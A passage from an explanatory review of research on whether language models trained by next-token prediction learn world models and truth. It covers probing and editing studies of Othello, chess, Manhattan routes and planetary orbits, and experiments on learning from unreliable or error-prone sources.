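where $ marks the end of the text. Each side compares adding y with stopping. On the right, y merely repeats itself and tells the listener nothing. If the ratio on the left is the same, y tells the listener nothing after x either. An erratum later added that the equation can also hold when x and y almost contradict each other.

The "worlds" in these proofs are the speakers' beliefs, so the text can be full of falsehoods as long as the speakers believe them. A perfect predictor would therefore contain enough information to recover which statements follow from which in the authors' language, but not necessarily which are true. Inverting authors would leave the probability of every text unchanged. The same paper proves more generally that a relation between meanings can be recovered only if any two sets of meanings that disagree about it assign different probabilities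 to at least one text. Truth fails a similar condition in the two libraries, because every text has the same probability in both.

The test also requires a lot of text. By the paper's estimate, someone who counted sentences would need about 10¹⁰ sentences, roughly the size of GPT-3's training data, to apply it to four-word sentences, and about 10¹⁷ to apply it to ten-word sentences. A language model can estimate the probabilities of sentences it has never seen, but the test depends on p(yy), the probability that someone says the same thing twice in a row. Such repetitions are so rare that training does little to make a model's estimates of their probabilities accurate.

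### The test on real text

Two years later, *Can You Learn Semantics Through Next-Word Prediction?* (Merrill, Wu and colleagues, 2024) applied the test to models including GPT-2 and Llama 2, using pairs of sentences that people had labelled as entailing or not. The scores distinguished the two kinds of pair better than chance on all the broad collections, and models that predicted text better generally separated them better. But the effect was the opposite of the one predicted, so a classifier had to reverse the score to work. Sentences that followed from the previous one tended to be more likely than the theory predicted. The reversal remained when the researchers left out contradictory pairs. Sentences built around "and" and "or", however, mostly followed the original theory.

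The likely reason is that people repeat themselves more than Gricean speakers do. In sampled documents, the researchers found that the preceding five sentences entailed the next one in 0.24% of cases on Wikipedia and 1.88% in a collection of news articles. By their rough calculation, speakers who avoided redundancy would write an entailed sentence at most about once in 22,000 sentences. Of the redundant sentences they examined, 44% were repetitions and 36% were summaries or conclusions. For example, a reviewer describes several faults in some oysters and then writes that they were disappointing.

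The reversal remained unexplained after allowing for speakers who repeat themselves in case the listener missed something. It might occur because speakers explain first and then state a conclusion, but that account does not yet predict that "and" and "or" behave differently. Systematic errors in the models' probabilities could also be responsible.

The models' probabilities carry information about entailment, but anyone who interpreted them using the standard theory of how people write would have got most of the answers backwards. The researchers found the right direction by comparing the scores with human labels, and could not have found it from the sentence probabilities alone.

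## Models trained on games, maps and orbits

The formal results describe perfect predictors. To see what real networks learn, researchers have trained small ones on sequences from simple, fully known worlds, such as a board game, a street map or a set of planets. They can compare the network's activations with the true state at every step. In the most informative of these experiments, the researcher also knew something about the people who produced the sequences.

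### Othello with random players

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on a 64-square board. A player may place a disc only where it traps a line of the opponent's discs, which then change colour. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a transformer, Othello-GPT, on transcripts of Othello games. The transcripts contained only the names of the squares played, without the board or the rules. The main training set was 20 million games in which a computer chose legal moves at random.

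The paper defines world models as "understandable models of the process producing the sequences they are trained on". A model of the players would also fit that definition. But these players moved at random and had no skill, plans or habits to infer, so the process was little more than the board and the rules.

After training, the network's top prediction was an illegal move only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training. To check for memorization, the researchers picked one of the four possible opening moves and trained another copy without any game that began with it. That copy predicted an illegal move 0.02% of the time on games it had not seen.

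A small nonlinear probe misclassified 1.7% of the board's squares, compared with about 26% when the network's weights were random. The researchers then changed the activations until the probe classified one disc as the opposite colour, without changing the transcript. The network's predictions then fitted the altered position, with an average of 0.12 wrong or missing moves, compared with 2.68 without the edit. The edits worked even for positions that no legal game can reach.

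Linear probes for black and white discs had failed. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) found that linear probes for "mine" and "yours", relative to the player about to move, read up to 99.6% of squares correctly. The rule for a legal move is the same for both players in those terms. Adding a single vector for "mine" or "yours" changed the predicted moves as effectively as the earlier, more elaborate edits. In the second half of a game, the network often computed the legal moves in an earlier layer than the complete board, so it had probably learned shortcuts as well, but editing the board representation still changed its predictions at that stage.

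The results were weaker for a copy of the network trained on about 110,000 human games. It predicted illegal moves 5.17% of the time, and the probe misread at least 9.4% of squares. The difference could come from human players' purposes, which random play lacks, or from the much smaller number of games. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (Yuan and Søgaard, 2025) compared human and random games at equal sizes, using seven kinds of language model. Models trained from scratch on 20,000 human games predicted illegal moves 5% to 18% of the time, compared with 24% to 38% for those trained on 20,000 random games. The shortage of games therefore probably explains much of the weaker result. The comparison doesn't show that models learn the board better from human games, because each model was tested on games from its own source, and a move that people often play in a familiar position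 is usually legal.

### Board and player in one network

Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, also suspected that the human Othello games were too few, and turned to chess. He trained networks of 8 and 16 layers to predict the next character in 16 million human games from the website Lichess. The text listed the moves but gave neither the position nor the players' ratings. Predicting such games well requires information about both, because the position determines which moves are possible and the player's strength affects which one they choose.

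Karvonen found that the larger network represented both the board state and the players' skill. A linear probe identified the contents of a square with 99.6% accuracy, compared with 74.7% for a network with random weights. Another probe separated players with Elo ratings (the usual measure of chess strength) below 1550 from those above 2050 with 90.5% accuracy, compared with 69.3% for the random network. The skill probe's task was easier because it left out the players in between, although most games in the data fell between 1550 and 1900.

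Accuracy for the board position peaked at layer 12 of 16, and accuracy for the player's skill peaked at the last layer. Karvonen hypothesizes that the network computes the position and the possible moves while it estimates the player's skill, and that this estimate influences the choice of move in the final layers.

In *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024) analysed an eight-layer chess network with sparse autoencoders. These learn, without labels, to reconstruct a network's activations from a few features at a time. Some features responded to a knight on a particular square, or to a rook threatening a queen anywhere on the board. Many others responded only to particular characters in the text.

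To test whether the network used its internal representation of the board, Karvonen picked a piece that it was about to move and subtracted the vector for that piece on that square from the activations, leaving the transcript unchanged. Judged against a board without the piece, only 40.5% of the network's moves were legal before the edit, mostly because it kept moving the missing piece. After the edit, 92.0% were legal. The edit also made the positions of other pieces less distinct.

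For skill, Karvonen averaged the activations over 2,000 games by strong players and subtracted the average over 2,000 games by weak ones. The network then played against the weakest setting of the chess program Stockfish, rated about 1300, with this skill vector added, subtracted or left out. Its win rates, with a draw counting as half a win, were:

| Start of the game | Vector subtracted | No edit | Vector added |
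|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 11.9% | 69.6% | 72.3% |
| After 20 random moves | 5.9% | 16.7% | 43.2% |

Twenty random moves look like the work of very weak players. Suppose, for illustration, that weak players blunder on 20% of their moves, strong players blunder on 2%, and both are equally common. After three blunders in a row, a weak player is 1,000 times as likely as a strong one. A good model should then predict more blunders, even if it could find better moves. Karvonen's skill probe classified 99.4% of 4,000 games with random openings as low-skill, which fits this account. But the probe could output only two labels and was trained on ordinary games, so this result alone would be weak evidence.

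The edit is much better evidence. Karvonen added the same vector in every position, so the vector could not contain information about which move was good on a particular board. The network must already have been able to find better moves than it was playing. The vector also does not simply improve play in general, since it raised the win rate by less than three percentage points from the normal starting position. Karvonen suggests that the network had little room to improve from that position because the average rating in its training games, 1690, was above the network's own level, though some chess models do outplay their training data. After random openings, the network's estimate of the players' skill had been making its moves worse.

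Subtracting the vector from the normal start cut the win rate to 11.9%, although more than 98% of the network's moves were still legal. It played like a weak player but still kept track of the pieces. Hubinger and colleagues would expect the model of the scene to persist like this when the author changes. But the evidence is indirect, because Karvonen limited the edit's strength to keep the moves legal.

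Some chess networks receive the player's rating as an input. *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (2026) reports that one of them, Maia-3, represents the rating as a mixture of a "weak" vector and a "strong" one. A rating of 1500 is 70% weak and 30% strong. *Playing Dumb* (2026) describes experiments that change only the rating given to such a network, while the position and the weights stay fixed. In many positions, the network's choice changes from a mistake to the best move as the rating rises, as the simulator view would predict. But these networks receive both the position and the rating as inputs, so they do not show that prediction leads a network to infer either one.

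### Forcing illegal moves

In *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, Balogh and Jelasity (2026) trained 24 chess networks, some of them on Karvonen's Lichess games, and tried to make them play illegal moves. On ordinary test games, the networks with large training sets made legal moves at least 99.75% of the time. In the strongest attack, the opponent used the network's probabilities to choose the legal move most likely to lead to an illegal reply.

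Every network sometimes broke the rules. The attack led the network trained on Lichess games by ordinary next-token prediction to make an illegal move in about 38% of games that began with openings from the training data, and in 86% of games that began with 60 random moves. When the opponent simply moved at random, the figures were 11% and about 50%. Balogh and Jelasity think the network seems reliable in familiar play because it concentrates on the few moves that good players would consider. If so, some of its apparent knowledge of the rules is knowledge of what people tend to play.

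They also argue that the board a probe recovers has little causal connection with the network's moves. In one attack, the opponent tried to confuse the board probe, and 81% of the Lichess network's illegal replies were also illegal on the board the probe recovered. In those cases, the activations contained enough information about the position to rule out the move, but the network still made it.

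Balogh and Jelasity probed only the last layer, which may explain why their result seems to contradict Karvonen's edits. When Karvonen edited just the fifth layer of his eight-layer network, 85.5% of its moves were legal on the altered board, compared with 42.5% when he edited just the last layer and 41.0% with no edit. By the last layer, the network has probably finished using the board. Both findings can therefore be right: these networks use an internal board in their middle layers, but not reliably enough to follow the rules in unfamiliar positions.

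Chess puzzles are a less direct test. Tang (2026), in *Generalization or Memorization?*, trained a 25-million-parameter network only on pairs of positions and best moves. On 600 checkmate puzzles, it beat ChessGPT, a 3-billion-parameter language model that other researchers had trained on text about chess. Tang concludes that pattern-matching largely explains the high scores of chess-trained language models. The result is a good reason not to infer a world model from puzzle scores, but it does not weaken the evidence from edits.

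### Taxi routes in Manhattan

In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024), Vafa, Chen and colleagues trained networks on turn-by-turn directions between intersections in Manhattan. They trained one network on each of three kinds of route: shortest paths, shortest paths after random changes to the length of each street (as if traffic varied), and random walks. All three networks almost always predicted a legal next turn. The one trained on shortest paths found the shortest route for 97% of new trips.

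Checking whether the next turn is legal is a weak test, because many intersections allow the same turns. The researchers therefore compared longer continuations. The network should accept the same directions after any two routes that lead to the same intersection on the way to the same destination. If the routes lead to different places, it should accept some directions after one route that it rejects after the other. The researchers also forced the networks to take detours.

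| Training routes | Probe finds the intersection | Same place treated alike | Different places told apart | Valid routes with 10% random detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 91% | 10% | 20% | 8% |
| Shortest paths with traffic | 92% | 5% | 24% | 3% |
| Random walks | 99% | 50% | 100% | 100% |

Efficient drivers never take some usable streets, so a network trained only on their routes cannot easily distinguish a street that is never worth taking from one that does not exist. Random walkers choose streets without regard to efficiency, so their routes contain more information about the map. The random-walk network also had the most data, with 91 million routes against 2.9 million for the shortest-path network. But the traffic network had 31 million and did about as badly as the shortest-path network, so the amount of data is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

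The test is also somewhat unfair to the networks trained on efficient routes. It counts a direction as accepted only if the network gives it a probability above 1%, so even a perfect predictor of efficient drivers would reject many legal turns. This problem does not affect the random-walk network, which still failed to treat the same place alike half of the time. When the researchers drew a map to fit that network's routes, they had to add streets that pointed in impossible directions or passed over other streets. A map drawn from correct routes with random errors added at the same rate was much closer to the real Manhattan, so the network's errors were not just occasional random mistakes.

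On the same tests, the Othello-GPT trained on random games scored almost perfectly, but the one trained on human games almost never treated two move sequences leading to the same board as equivalent. In both worlds, models learned the most about the rules from randomly generated sequences.

### Planets and forces

In the Canberra example, networks with nearly the same loss could differ after new training. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) used this idea as a test in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* They trained a network on the positions of planets in 10 million simulated solar systems, and it predicted new positions with an R² above 0.9999. They then trained it further to output the gravitational force on a planet. By Newton's law, that force is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and its sun and r is the distance between them.

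A network that already represented the masses and distances should have learned this easily, but it predicted the forces poorly. The researchers then searched for the formula that best described its predictions in each of five samples of solar systems. They got five different formulas, all nonsensical, including cos(cos(2.19 m₁)).

They ran a similar test on Othello. They gave each board a random label, 0 or 1, trained networks to predict the labels from a small sample of games, and checked whether the networks gave the same label to two games that reached the same board. A transformer that had already learned to predict Othello moves scored 0.70 out of 1, no better than the 0.71 of one that started from random weights. When the researchers trained networks to output the board, the networks often got the board wrong but the set of legal next moves right. A network may therefore track the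 board well enough to predict moves without using it to learn a new task.

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, blame part of the planetary failure on how Vafa and colleagues encoded the positions. Vafa's team divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and made each bin a separate token, so the network began with no information about which bins were next to each other. Even after training, its map of space was rough (R² of 0.86). Liu and colleagues gave their networks the coordinates as ordinary numbers and added noise during training so that errors would not build up.

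They then varied how many past positions a network could see. A network that saw two positions encoded the gravitational force almost perfectly in its activations (R² of 0.999). A network that saw 100 encoded the force less precisely (about 0.9) but encoded the shape of the planet's elliptical orbit almost perfectly (0.998). It also predicted better, because a curve fitted to many points is less sensitive to noise.

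Johannes Kepler described orbits as ellipses long before Newton explained them. The shape of an orbit is a fact about the world, so a network that finds the ellipse but not the force has still learned something true about the planet. But it has learned the description that best predicts its data, which may be of little use for other questions about planets. Liu and colleagues used probes but did not edit the activations, so they did not show that the networks used either quantity. All their planets also orbited a sun of the same mass, so the networks did not have to infer that mass.

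### From transcripts to prose

These experiments prove that next-token prediction can produce a usable model of a world and, in chess, a model of the player as well, but they do not prove that it does so in a large language model. Karvonen's networks had at most 50 million parameters and were trained only on chess. A large language model has far more parameters but must divide them among many subjects, some of which appear in only a few documents. It might track the state of the world in one subject, as the chess networks track the board, and rely only on patterns in the text for another.

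Failures in models trained on games, maps or orbits may not carry over to large language models either. In their 2024 study, Vafa and colleagues also gave large language models puzzles about three people in three seats. GPT-4 solved every puzzle whose clues allowed only one arrangement. But when two sets of clues allowed the same arrangements, it was consistent about which further statements were possible in only 21% of cases. The test was strict, since one inconsistent answer out of five counted as a failure. GPT-4 is also now several generations old.

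Researchers who study games also know which facts to test for. Even so, the first linear probes of Othello-GPT failed because researchers trained them to classify discs as black or white, while the model represented discs as belonging to the current player or the opponent. Nobody has a complete list of the facts behind ordinary prose, so a failed probe of a model trained on prose may only mean that the researchers chose the wrong description.

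The biggest difference from ordinary text is that a game transcript is complete and cannot be wrong. Playing a move changes the position, but writing that Sydney is the capital of Australia does not make it the capital. Lichess rejects illegal moves, so weak players' transcripts contain bad moves but no false statements about where the pieces are. Karvonen's skill vector therefore represents how well someone plays, and his experiments could not show what a network does when an author states a false belief as fact.

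## Models trained on sources that make mistakes

A network trained on text by authors who state false beliefs as fact might learn their errors, the facts, or both. To find out which, researchers have simulated authors whose mistakes they control and compared the trained network's answers with the facts. Much of this work builds on another chess study, which explains how a network can outperform everyone it learned from.

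### A chess network that outplayed its sources

In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained networks with 50 million parameters to predict human chess games from Lichess. One network was trained only on games by players rated up to 1000, and two others had caps of 1300 and 1500.

How well the networks played depended on the sampling temperature, which controls how a program draws the next token from a network's probabilities. At a temperature of 1, the program draws each token with the probability the network assigns it. Near 0, it almost always takes the most probable token. At a temperature of 0.001, the networks with caps of 1000 and 1300 both played at a rating of about 1500, but the network with a cap of 1500 did not exceed its cap.

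Zhang and colleagues call it transcendence when a model scores higher than the best of its sources. They prove that this cannot happen at a temperature of 1 if the network fits its data perfectly and every source is equally likely to supply the answer to any given question. The network's output is then the average of the sources' outputs, so its expected score R is the average of theirs:

R(model) = (R₁ + R₂ + … + Rₖ) / k ≤ the largest Rᵢ

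Lowering the temperature can remove this limit. The proof shows that a model can beat its best source at all sufficiently low temperatures if and only if always choosing the most probable answer would beat that source.

Suppose two players face the same position. Each plays the good move 40% of the time and a blunder the other 60%, but their blunders are different. A network that imitates both assigns a probability of 40% to the good move and 30% to each blunder. At a temperature of 1, it plays the good move 40% of the time, just as they do. At a temperature near 0, it plays the good move every time. Low temperature works like a majority vote, which succeeds here because the players make different mistakes.

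In real games the improvement came mostly from a few positions. Zhang and colleagues lowered the temperature from 1 to 0.001 for the network with the lowest cap. The average chance of winning after a move, estimated with Stockfish, rose by about two percentage points, but in some positions the chance rose by more than five. This fits the idea that weak players often play reasonably until they blunder at a critical moment.

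The paper attributes the third network's failure to a lack of diversity in the players' moves. In positions that occurred often enough to measure, moves were most varied among players rated up to 1000, less varied among those rated up to 1300, and least varied among those rated up to 1500. A player rated 1000 may play like a 1500-rated player who makes random mistakes, but a player rated 1500 does not play like a 2000-rated player who makes them. The explanation is plausible, but it rests on three networks and on positions mostly from the beginnings and ends of games.

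The network also could not literally count votes for much of a game, because most mid-game positions occur only once in the data. It has to pool moves from different positions that it represents as similar, and an internal board would help it do that. However, the gain does not require any representation of what makes a move good. Zhang and colleagues also note that removing errors in this way is not evidence that a network can find solutions that human experts could not.

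### A hundred experts, each right a fifth of the time

In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied statements of fact rather than chess moves. They kept the structure of a real knowledge graph, a large collection of facts linking people, places and other things, but replaced the names with invented ones so that a model could not rely on earlier training for the answers. Then they gave each simulated expert its own copy of the graph with errors in it.

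In the hardest version of the main experiment, each fact had a 20% chance of being right in any one expert's copy. Otherwise, the correct entity was replaced with a wrong one of the same type, such as a different country. The researchers generated ten million paragraphs of simple sentences from the experts' graphs and trained GPT-2 on them. With 100 experts, the network completed more than 80% of the facts correctly when it always gave its most probable answer. At a temperature of 1, its accuracy stayed close to that of the experts.

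The number of experts matters because the right answer needs more votes than any wrong one. Among five experts who are each right 20% of the time, two or more are right about a given fact only 26% of the time. The rest of the time, the right answer gets at most one vote, like most of the wrong ones. Among 100 such experts, about 20 give the right answer, while the other 80 or so give many different wrong ones.

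The contrast between temperatures shows that the network contained information both about the facts and about how often its sources got them right. When the program sampled from the network's full distribution, the answers reproduced the sources' error rate. The most probable answer in that same distribution was usually correct, so the facts could also be recovered from it. If the network had been tested only at a temperature of 1, it would have seemed unable to answer more accurately than its sources.

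But the network could produce this peak in the distribution without a world model. It could have stored, for each question, a list of answers and how often authors gave them. Such a list would produce the same results at both temperatures without marking the most common answer as true or representing the fact separately from the people reporting it. Abreu and colleagues measured answers, not activations, so their experiment does not show which kind of representation the network had.

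### Experts who keep to their subjects

Abreu and colleagues call this removal of scattered errors "skill denoising." Their taxonomy has two more forms of transcendence, one for cases where a simple vote would fail and one for cases where no author knows the answer.

Skill selection relies on people writing more about what they know. Imagine a lawyer and a doctor who are each right about 90% of questions in their own field and 30% in the other's. If both write equally about everything, a perfect imitator at a temperature of 1 is right 60% of the time in each field, and so no better overall than either of them. If each writes 90% of the text about their own field, the imitator's accuracy in each field becomes

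0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.84

The model now beats both sources without any change of temperature. The impossibility proof does not apply, because the sources are no longer equally likely to answer every question. Abreu and colleagues prove that beating two experts this way requires a positive link between one expert's advantage on a question and how much more likely that expert is to write about it.

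They tested this by dividing their graph into 5,000 areas of expertise and varying how strictly the experts kept to the areas they knew. Even when each expert was right about only 1% or 10% of the whole graph, the network reached almost perfect accuracy if there were enough experts and they mostly wrote about their own areas. Accuracy fell when the experts wrote more about other areas.

Skill generalization means combining facts that no single author knows all of. If one expert knows where a person was born and another knows that country's currency, a model trained on both might name the currency of the person's birthplace. Abreu and colleagues trained a one-billion-parameter Llama model on single facts and on 80,000 examples of two-step facts, each within one expert's knowledge. It then correctly answered 34% of the two-step questions that crossed between experts, compared with 20% for a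 baseline that used shortcuts such as the most common answer of the right type. Varying the wording of the single facts raised the figure to 37%, and letting the model write out the intermediate step raised it to over 60%.

The network could recall almost all the single facts when asked directly, so missing facts don't explain its failures. It seems to have stored many of them in a form it couldn't easily use in a further step. A map of the invented world would be more useful than facts stored this way. Writing out the intermediate step helps because it splits one question that no expert could answer into two, each of which some expert could answer.

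### Agents with different arithmetic

The reliable authors discussed so far have had only their right answers in common. Real authors also differ in other ways, which could reveal how reliable they are on subjects they have not yet mentioned. In *Personas as a way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*, Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023) propose that truthful sources share features, such as a formal style or agreement on certain facts, and that a network learns to group them. It can then infer from the context which group the writer belongs to and produce true or false statements accordingly. They use "persona" to mean such a group of similar sources, not a single speaker.

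To test this persona hypothesis, the researchers trained small transformers on arithmetic written by simulated agents. Each equation began with a label for the agent and used a new symbol for the operation. Each symbol had two possible meanings, and the researchers randomly chose one to count as true. For example, if a symbol's true meaning was addition and its other meaning was subtraction, a truthful agent given 3 and 2 would usually write 5, while an untruthful one would usually write 1.

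In one version, some agents were right at least 80% of the time on every operation, and others were right at most 20% of the time. In the other, each agent was truthful about some operations and untruthful about others, so there was no generally truthful group. Joshi and colleagues then introduced agents for whom the training data included answers on three operations but not on a fourth. When the training data contained a truthful group, the network extended both truthful and untruthful agents' behaviour to the fourth operation. Without that group, it had no consistent way to do so. It even predicted false answers for an agent truthful about all three known operations, because the most similar agent in the training data was wrong about the fourth.

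The researchers also looked inside the network just before it wrote an answer. Whichever agent was writing, probes recovered both the true answer (with 92% to 100% accuracy) and the false one (79% to 96%). Control probes for the answer to an unrelated operation reached only about 45% to 48% and 24% to 25% respectively. This suggests that the network calculated both answers and then used its estimate of the agent to choose between them. It resembles a network that represents Canberra as the capital while predicting the text of an author who will get it wrong. But Joshi and colleagues did not edit the network's representation of either answer to see whether the output changed.

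A bigger problem is that "true" was only the researchers' label. In one of the probing experiments, two agents mostly used one set of meanings and two mostly used the other. As with the honest and inverting authors, the equations contained no information about which group described the world. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that networks learn groups of authors than that they learn truth.

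### Fine-tuning on unrelated truths

Joshi and colleagues also tested Alpaca, a language model that had already received training to follow instructions. They trained it further on questions from TruthfulQA, a benchmark built around popular misconceptions, and tested it on 164 other questions from the same set. Some copies learned to give truthful answers and others learned to give untruthful ones. As controls, the researchers trained further copies on the same number of ordinary questions from two other collections, TriviaQA and MS MARCO. They also used a separate set of 83 questions about misconceptions. The percentages of truthful answers were:

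| Further training | TruthfulQA, automatic judge | TruthfulQA, human judges | Separate misconceptions, human judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.0% | 31.7% | 54.2% |
| Truthful answers | 74.4% | 58.0% | 59.4% |
| Untruthful answers | 9.8% | 6.7% | 30.7% |
| TriviaQA | 24.4% | 15.2% | 45.3% |
| MS MARCO | 37.8% | 21.3% | 49.2% |

The training questions contained almost no facts that would help with the test questions. For instance, learning that blood type has no effect on personality does not teach a model that one day's weather is weak evidence about the climate. The changes therefore more likely came from a shift in which answers the model gives than from new knowledge. Training on a fifth of the questions worked about as well as training on four-fifths, which also suggests that the model was choosing differently among answers it could already produce.

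The rise is harder to interpret than the fall. Many TruthfulQA questions assume something false, so a model can improve its score just by learning to reject the assumption, as Joshi and colleagues acknowledge. On the separate questions, truthful training raised the score by only five points, well within the margin of error, while untruthful training lowered it by more than 23. The best-supported conclusion is that training on a few hundred popular falsehoods can shift a model toward others on unrelated subjects. The persona hypothesis predicts this, but it is evidence about a type of author, and a shift toward truth in general is less certain.

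### Why one error predicts another

A network has a reason to track reliability only if errors come in groups. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, work out how much this is worth in a simple case. Each training text contains two statements. With probability ρ both are correct, and otherwise both have random answers. If the number of possible answers is very large, a network that knows which kind of text it is reading saves the following amount on the second answer:

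H₂(ρ) = −ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂ (1 − ρ)

A network gains much less by checking for errors when nearly all of the texts are correct. The saving falls from one bit when half are correct to about 0.08 bits when 99% are.

Small transformers trained on such texts still learned to do so, but slowly. With 99% of the texts correct, they memorized the correct answers within about 1,000 training steps and at first predicted them even after a false statement. Their activations clearly separated true texts from false ones only after about 7,500 steps, and at about the same time they became less confident about the second answer in false texts. The texts had no labels or differences of style, so the networks had to memorize the usual answer before they could compare the first statement with it and infer whether the author was reliable.

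Unlike the arithmetic agents' texts, these texts were not symmetric between true and false answers. The true answer for each subject recurred while the false ones were random, so the network could treat the most frequent answer as the true one.

Evidence that real falsehoods cluster is weaker. Ravfogel and colleagues cite news articles in which annotators had labelled events as certainly true or certainly false. Pairs of "false" events from the same article were about twice as common as chance would predict. But these labels record whether an article presents an event as having happened, so an accurate report that a planned strike did not take place would contain a "false" event. Their test of the eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 is more relevant. When two false sentences came before a statement about what language someone speaks, the model gave the correct language less than a quarter of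 the probability it gave after two true sentences.

### One problem, two solutions

*Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (Krestnikov, 2026) examines what happens when right and wrong answers are equally frequent, so that frequency doesn't distinguish them. Networks learned from 5,000 math problems, each appearing once with a correct solution and once with an incorrect one. In one version of the training text, each wrong solution contained a random error. In another, the wrong solutions to each type of problem all followed the same false rule, such as expanding a(b + c) as ab + c.

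When errors are random, comparing the probability of the correct solution with that of one wrong solution greatly overstates how strongly a network favors correct solutions. In this test, a network with 86 million parameters gave the correct solution the higher probability (averaged per token) in 87.4% of cases. But a random error in these problems could take 12 forms on average. A network that has learned only that half of all solutions contain some error, and not which error, gives the correct solution a probability of 50% and each of 12 wrong ones about 4%. The correct solution then has the higher probability in every comparison, although right and wrong solutions have the same total probability.

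Krestnikov therefore added up the probabilities of all the wrong solutions that the program for generating errors could have produced:

share = P(correct) / [P(correct) + Σ P(wrongᵢ)]

A network that only reproduces the frequencies in its training text gives the correct solution a 50% share, however many forms the error can take. With random errors, the share was 59.0% at 86 million parameters. It was below 50% in smaller networks, partly because they gave probability to wrong solutions that never occurred in training. With consistent false rules, the correct solution had no advantage at any size, and its share ranged from 43.5% to 48.8%. Most of that small shortfall arose because the false solutions were slightly shorter, which gives them more probability.

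In an early version of the paper, Krestnikov argued that networks favour whichever set of answers has the shorter description, and that true answers usually have the shorter one. But in later experiments, the correct solution's share did not rise as the false rule required the network to store more numbers. Krestnikov withdrew the claim and tested whether the network's preference depends on how easily it can predict the error.

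In that test, each wrong answer differed from the right one by an amount from a fixed table of ten. The last digit of one number in the problem determined which amount, so a network could learn to predict the error. Krestnikov scored these networks against the same set of about 17 possible errors as networks trained on random ones. The correct solution's shares on new problems were:

| How the wrong answer was chosen | 474 million parameters | 3.08 billion parameters |
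|---|---|---|
| At random | 54.9% | 56.6% |
| By one digit of the problem | 43.4% | 43.7% |
| By one consistent rule | 49.9% | 49.3% |

When the choice depended on the sum of two or three digits, which is harder to learn, the share at 474 million parameters returned to about 49%. Predictable errors therefore remove the advantage of the correct solution. When compared only with the wrong answer that the digit selected, the correct solution still had a 65% share at 474 million parameters, so the results don't show that the networks came to favour the false system. The correct solution's lower overall share could mean that the network was less sure of the arithmetic, and the two kinds of training text also contained different problems.

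The one exception among the consistent errors was a false rule that changed only the first multiplication in a solution. It left the correct solution with 55.6% at 86 million parameters, and Krestnikov has no explanation for this. So consistency alone does not determine the result. All these networks were far smaller than current language models and learned mostly formal mathematics.

### When most authors make the same mistake

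These experiments make it possible to say more exactly when a majority vote works. Let c be the proportion of authors who give the right answer, and let s be the proportion of wrong answers that are the single most popular error. The right answer is the most common one if

c > (1 − c) × s

If c is 20%, as for the simulated experts, the right answer is the most common one as long as no single error makes up a quarter or more of the wrong answers. Random errors across many possible entities easily meet this condition. The careless authors in the Canberra example name the right city 40% of the time. Canberra is still their most common answer if they spread their errors among several cities, but not if more than two-thirds of the errors are "Sydney". If everyone who is wrong says "Sydney", more than half of the authors must be right for Canberra to be the most common answer.

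When the most likely answer is wrong, a low temperature makes a network less accurate. At a temperature of 1, a network that imitates the careless authors still writes the correct answer, "Canberra", 40% of the time, but near 0 it always writes "Sydney".

Krestnikov's networks showed a similar difference between scattered and shared errors. When the training data contained four solutions following a consistent false rule for each correct one, the network gave the false solution the higher probability in 90% of pairs. When there were four different random errors for each correct solution, the network gave the correct one 36% of the probability, well above its 20% share of the solutions. Even when right and wrong solutions were equally common, networks generating the most probable token at each step solved 53% of new problems after training with random errors, but only 36% after training with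 the consistent false rules.

A language model can still give the right answer to a question that most people get wrong if it can identify more reliable authors by something other than their answer to that question. When specialists write most of the text on a subject, their answer can appear in that text more often than the popular mistake. A prompt written in the recognizable style of reliable authors can also elicit their answer, even when most people disagree with it.

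Training can also teach a network to favour facts from less reliable sources. Li, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Formality is Favored*, trained Llama 2 on conflicting biographies of invented people. When one version was written like a newspaper report and the other like a novel, the model gave the newspaper's facts the higher probability in 64% of tests. Correct spelling had a similar advantage over poor spelling. The researchers then added neutral documents about other invented people. When these agreed with the newspaper and novel versions equally often, the preference disappeared. When nine out of ten agreed with the novels, the model favoured the novels' facts instead, even about people whom no neutral document described.

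Agreement with other documents is a good guide to reliability when authors make independent mistakes. But when most authors repeat the same mistake, the few who are right disagree with the majority, and a network that learns from agreement may give less weight to their other statements too.

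## Whether new training documents teach a fact or an author

A pretrained network has already learned some facts about the world and some differences between authors. Researchers can fine-tune it, which means training it further on a narrow set of texts, and see which of its other answers change. Suppose the new texts all give Sydney as the capital of Australia. If the network learns this as a fact about the world, it should also start to place the Australian parliament in Sydney. If it instead learns what kind of author wrote the texts, it should start to make other mistakes that such an author would make, such as naming Istanbul as the capital of Turkey.

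Bayes' rule gives a rough idea of when to expect each result. In the Canberra example, 70% of authors are careful and right 98% of the time, and 30% are careless and right 40% of the time. Suppose one of them answers "yes" to a yes-or-no question. A reader who had thought both answers equally likely should now give "yes" a probability of 81%, but has learned nothing about whether the author is careless. A reader who had given "yes" a probability of 0.1% should raise it only to 0.4%, but should raise the probability that the author is careless from 30% to 92%. A reader therefore learns mostly about the world from plausible claims and mostly about the author from implausible ones.

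But if five independent authors all answer "yes", the sceptical reader's probability rises to about 55%. These numbers are only a guide to what fine-tuning might do, because networks do not learn by applying Bayes' rule to each sentence.

### An unnamed city

In the clearest case of fact-like spread, the training texts contradicted nothing the model had already learned. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on sentences that gave the distance or direction between known cities and a place with a label such as "City 50337". The five labeled places had the coordinates of Paris, São Paulo, Tokyo, New York and Lagos, with about 5,000 sentences for each. Every known city was at least 2,000 km from the labeled place, and the researchers added noise to the distances so they would not match figures the model had memorized.

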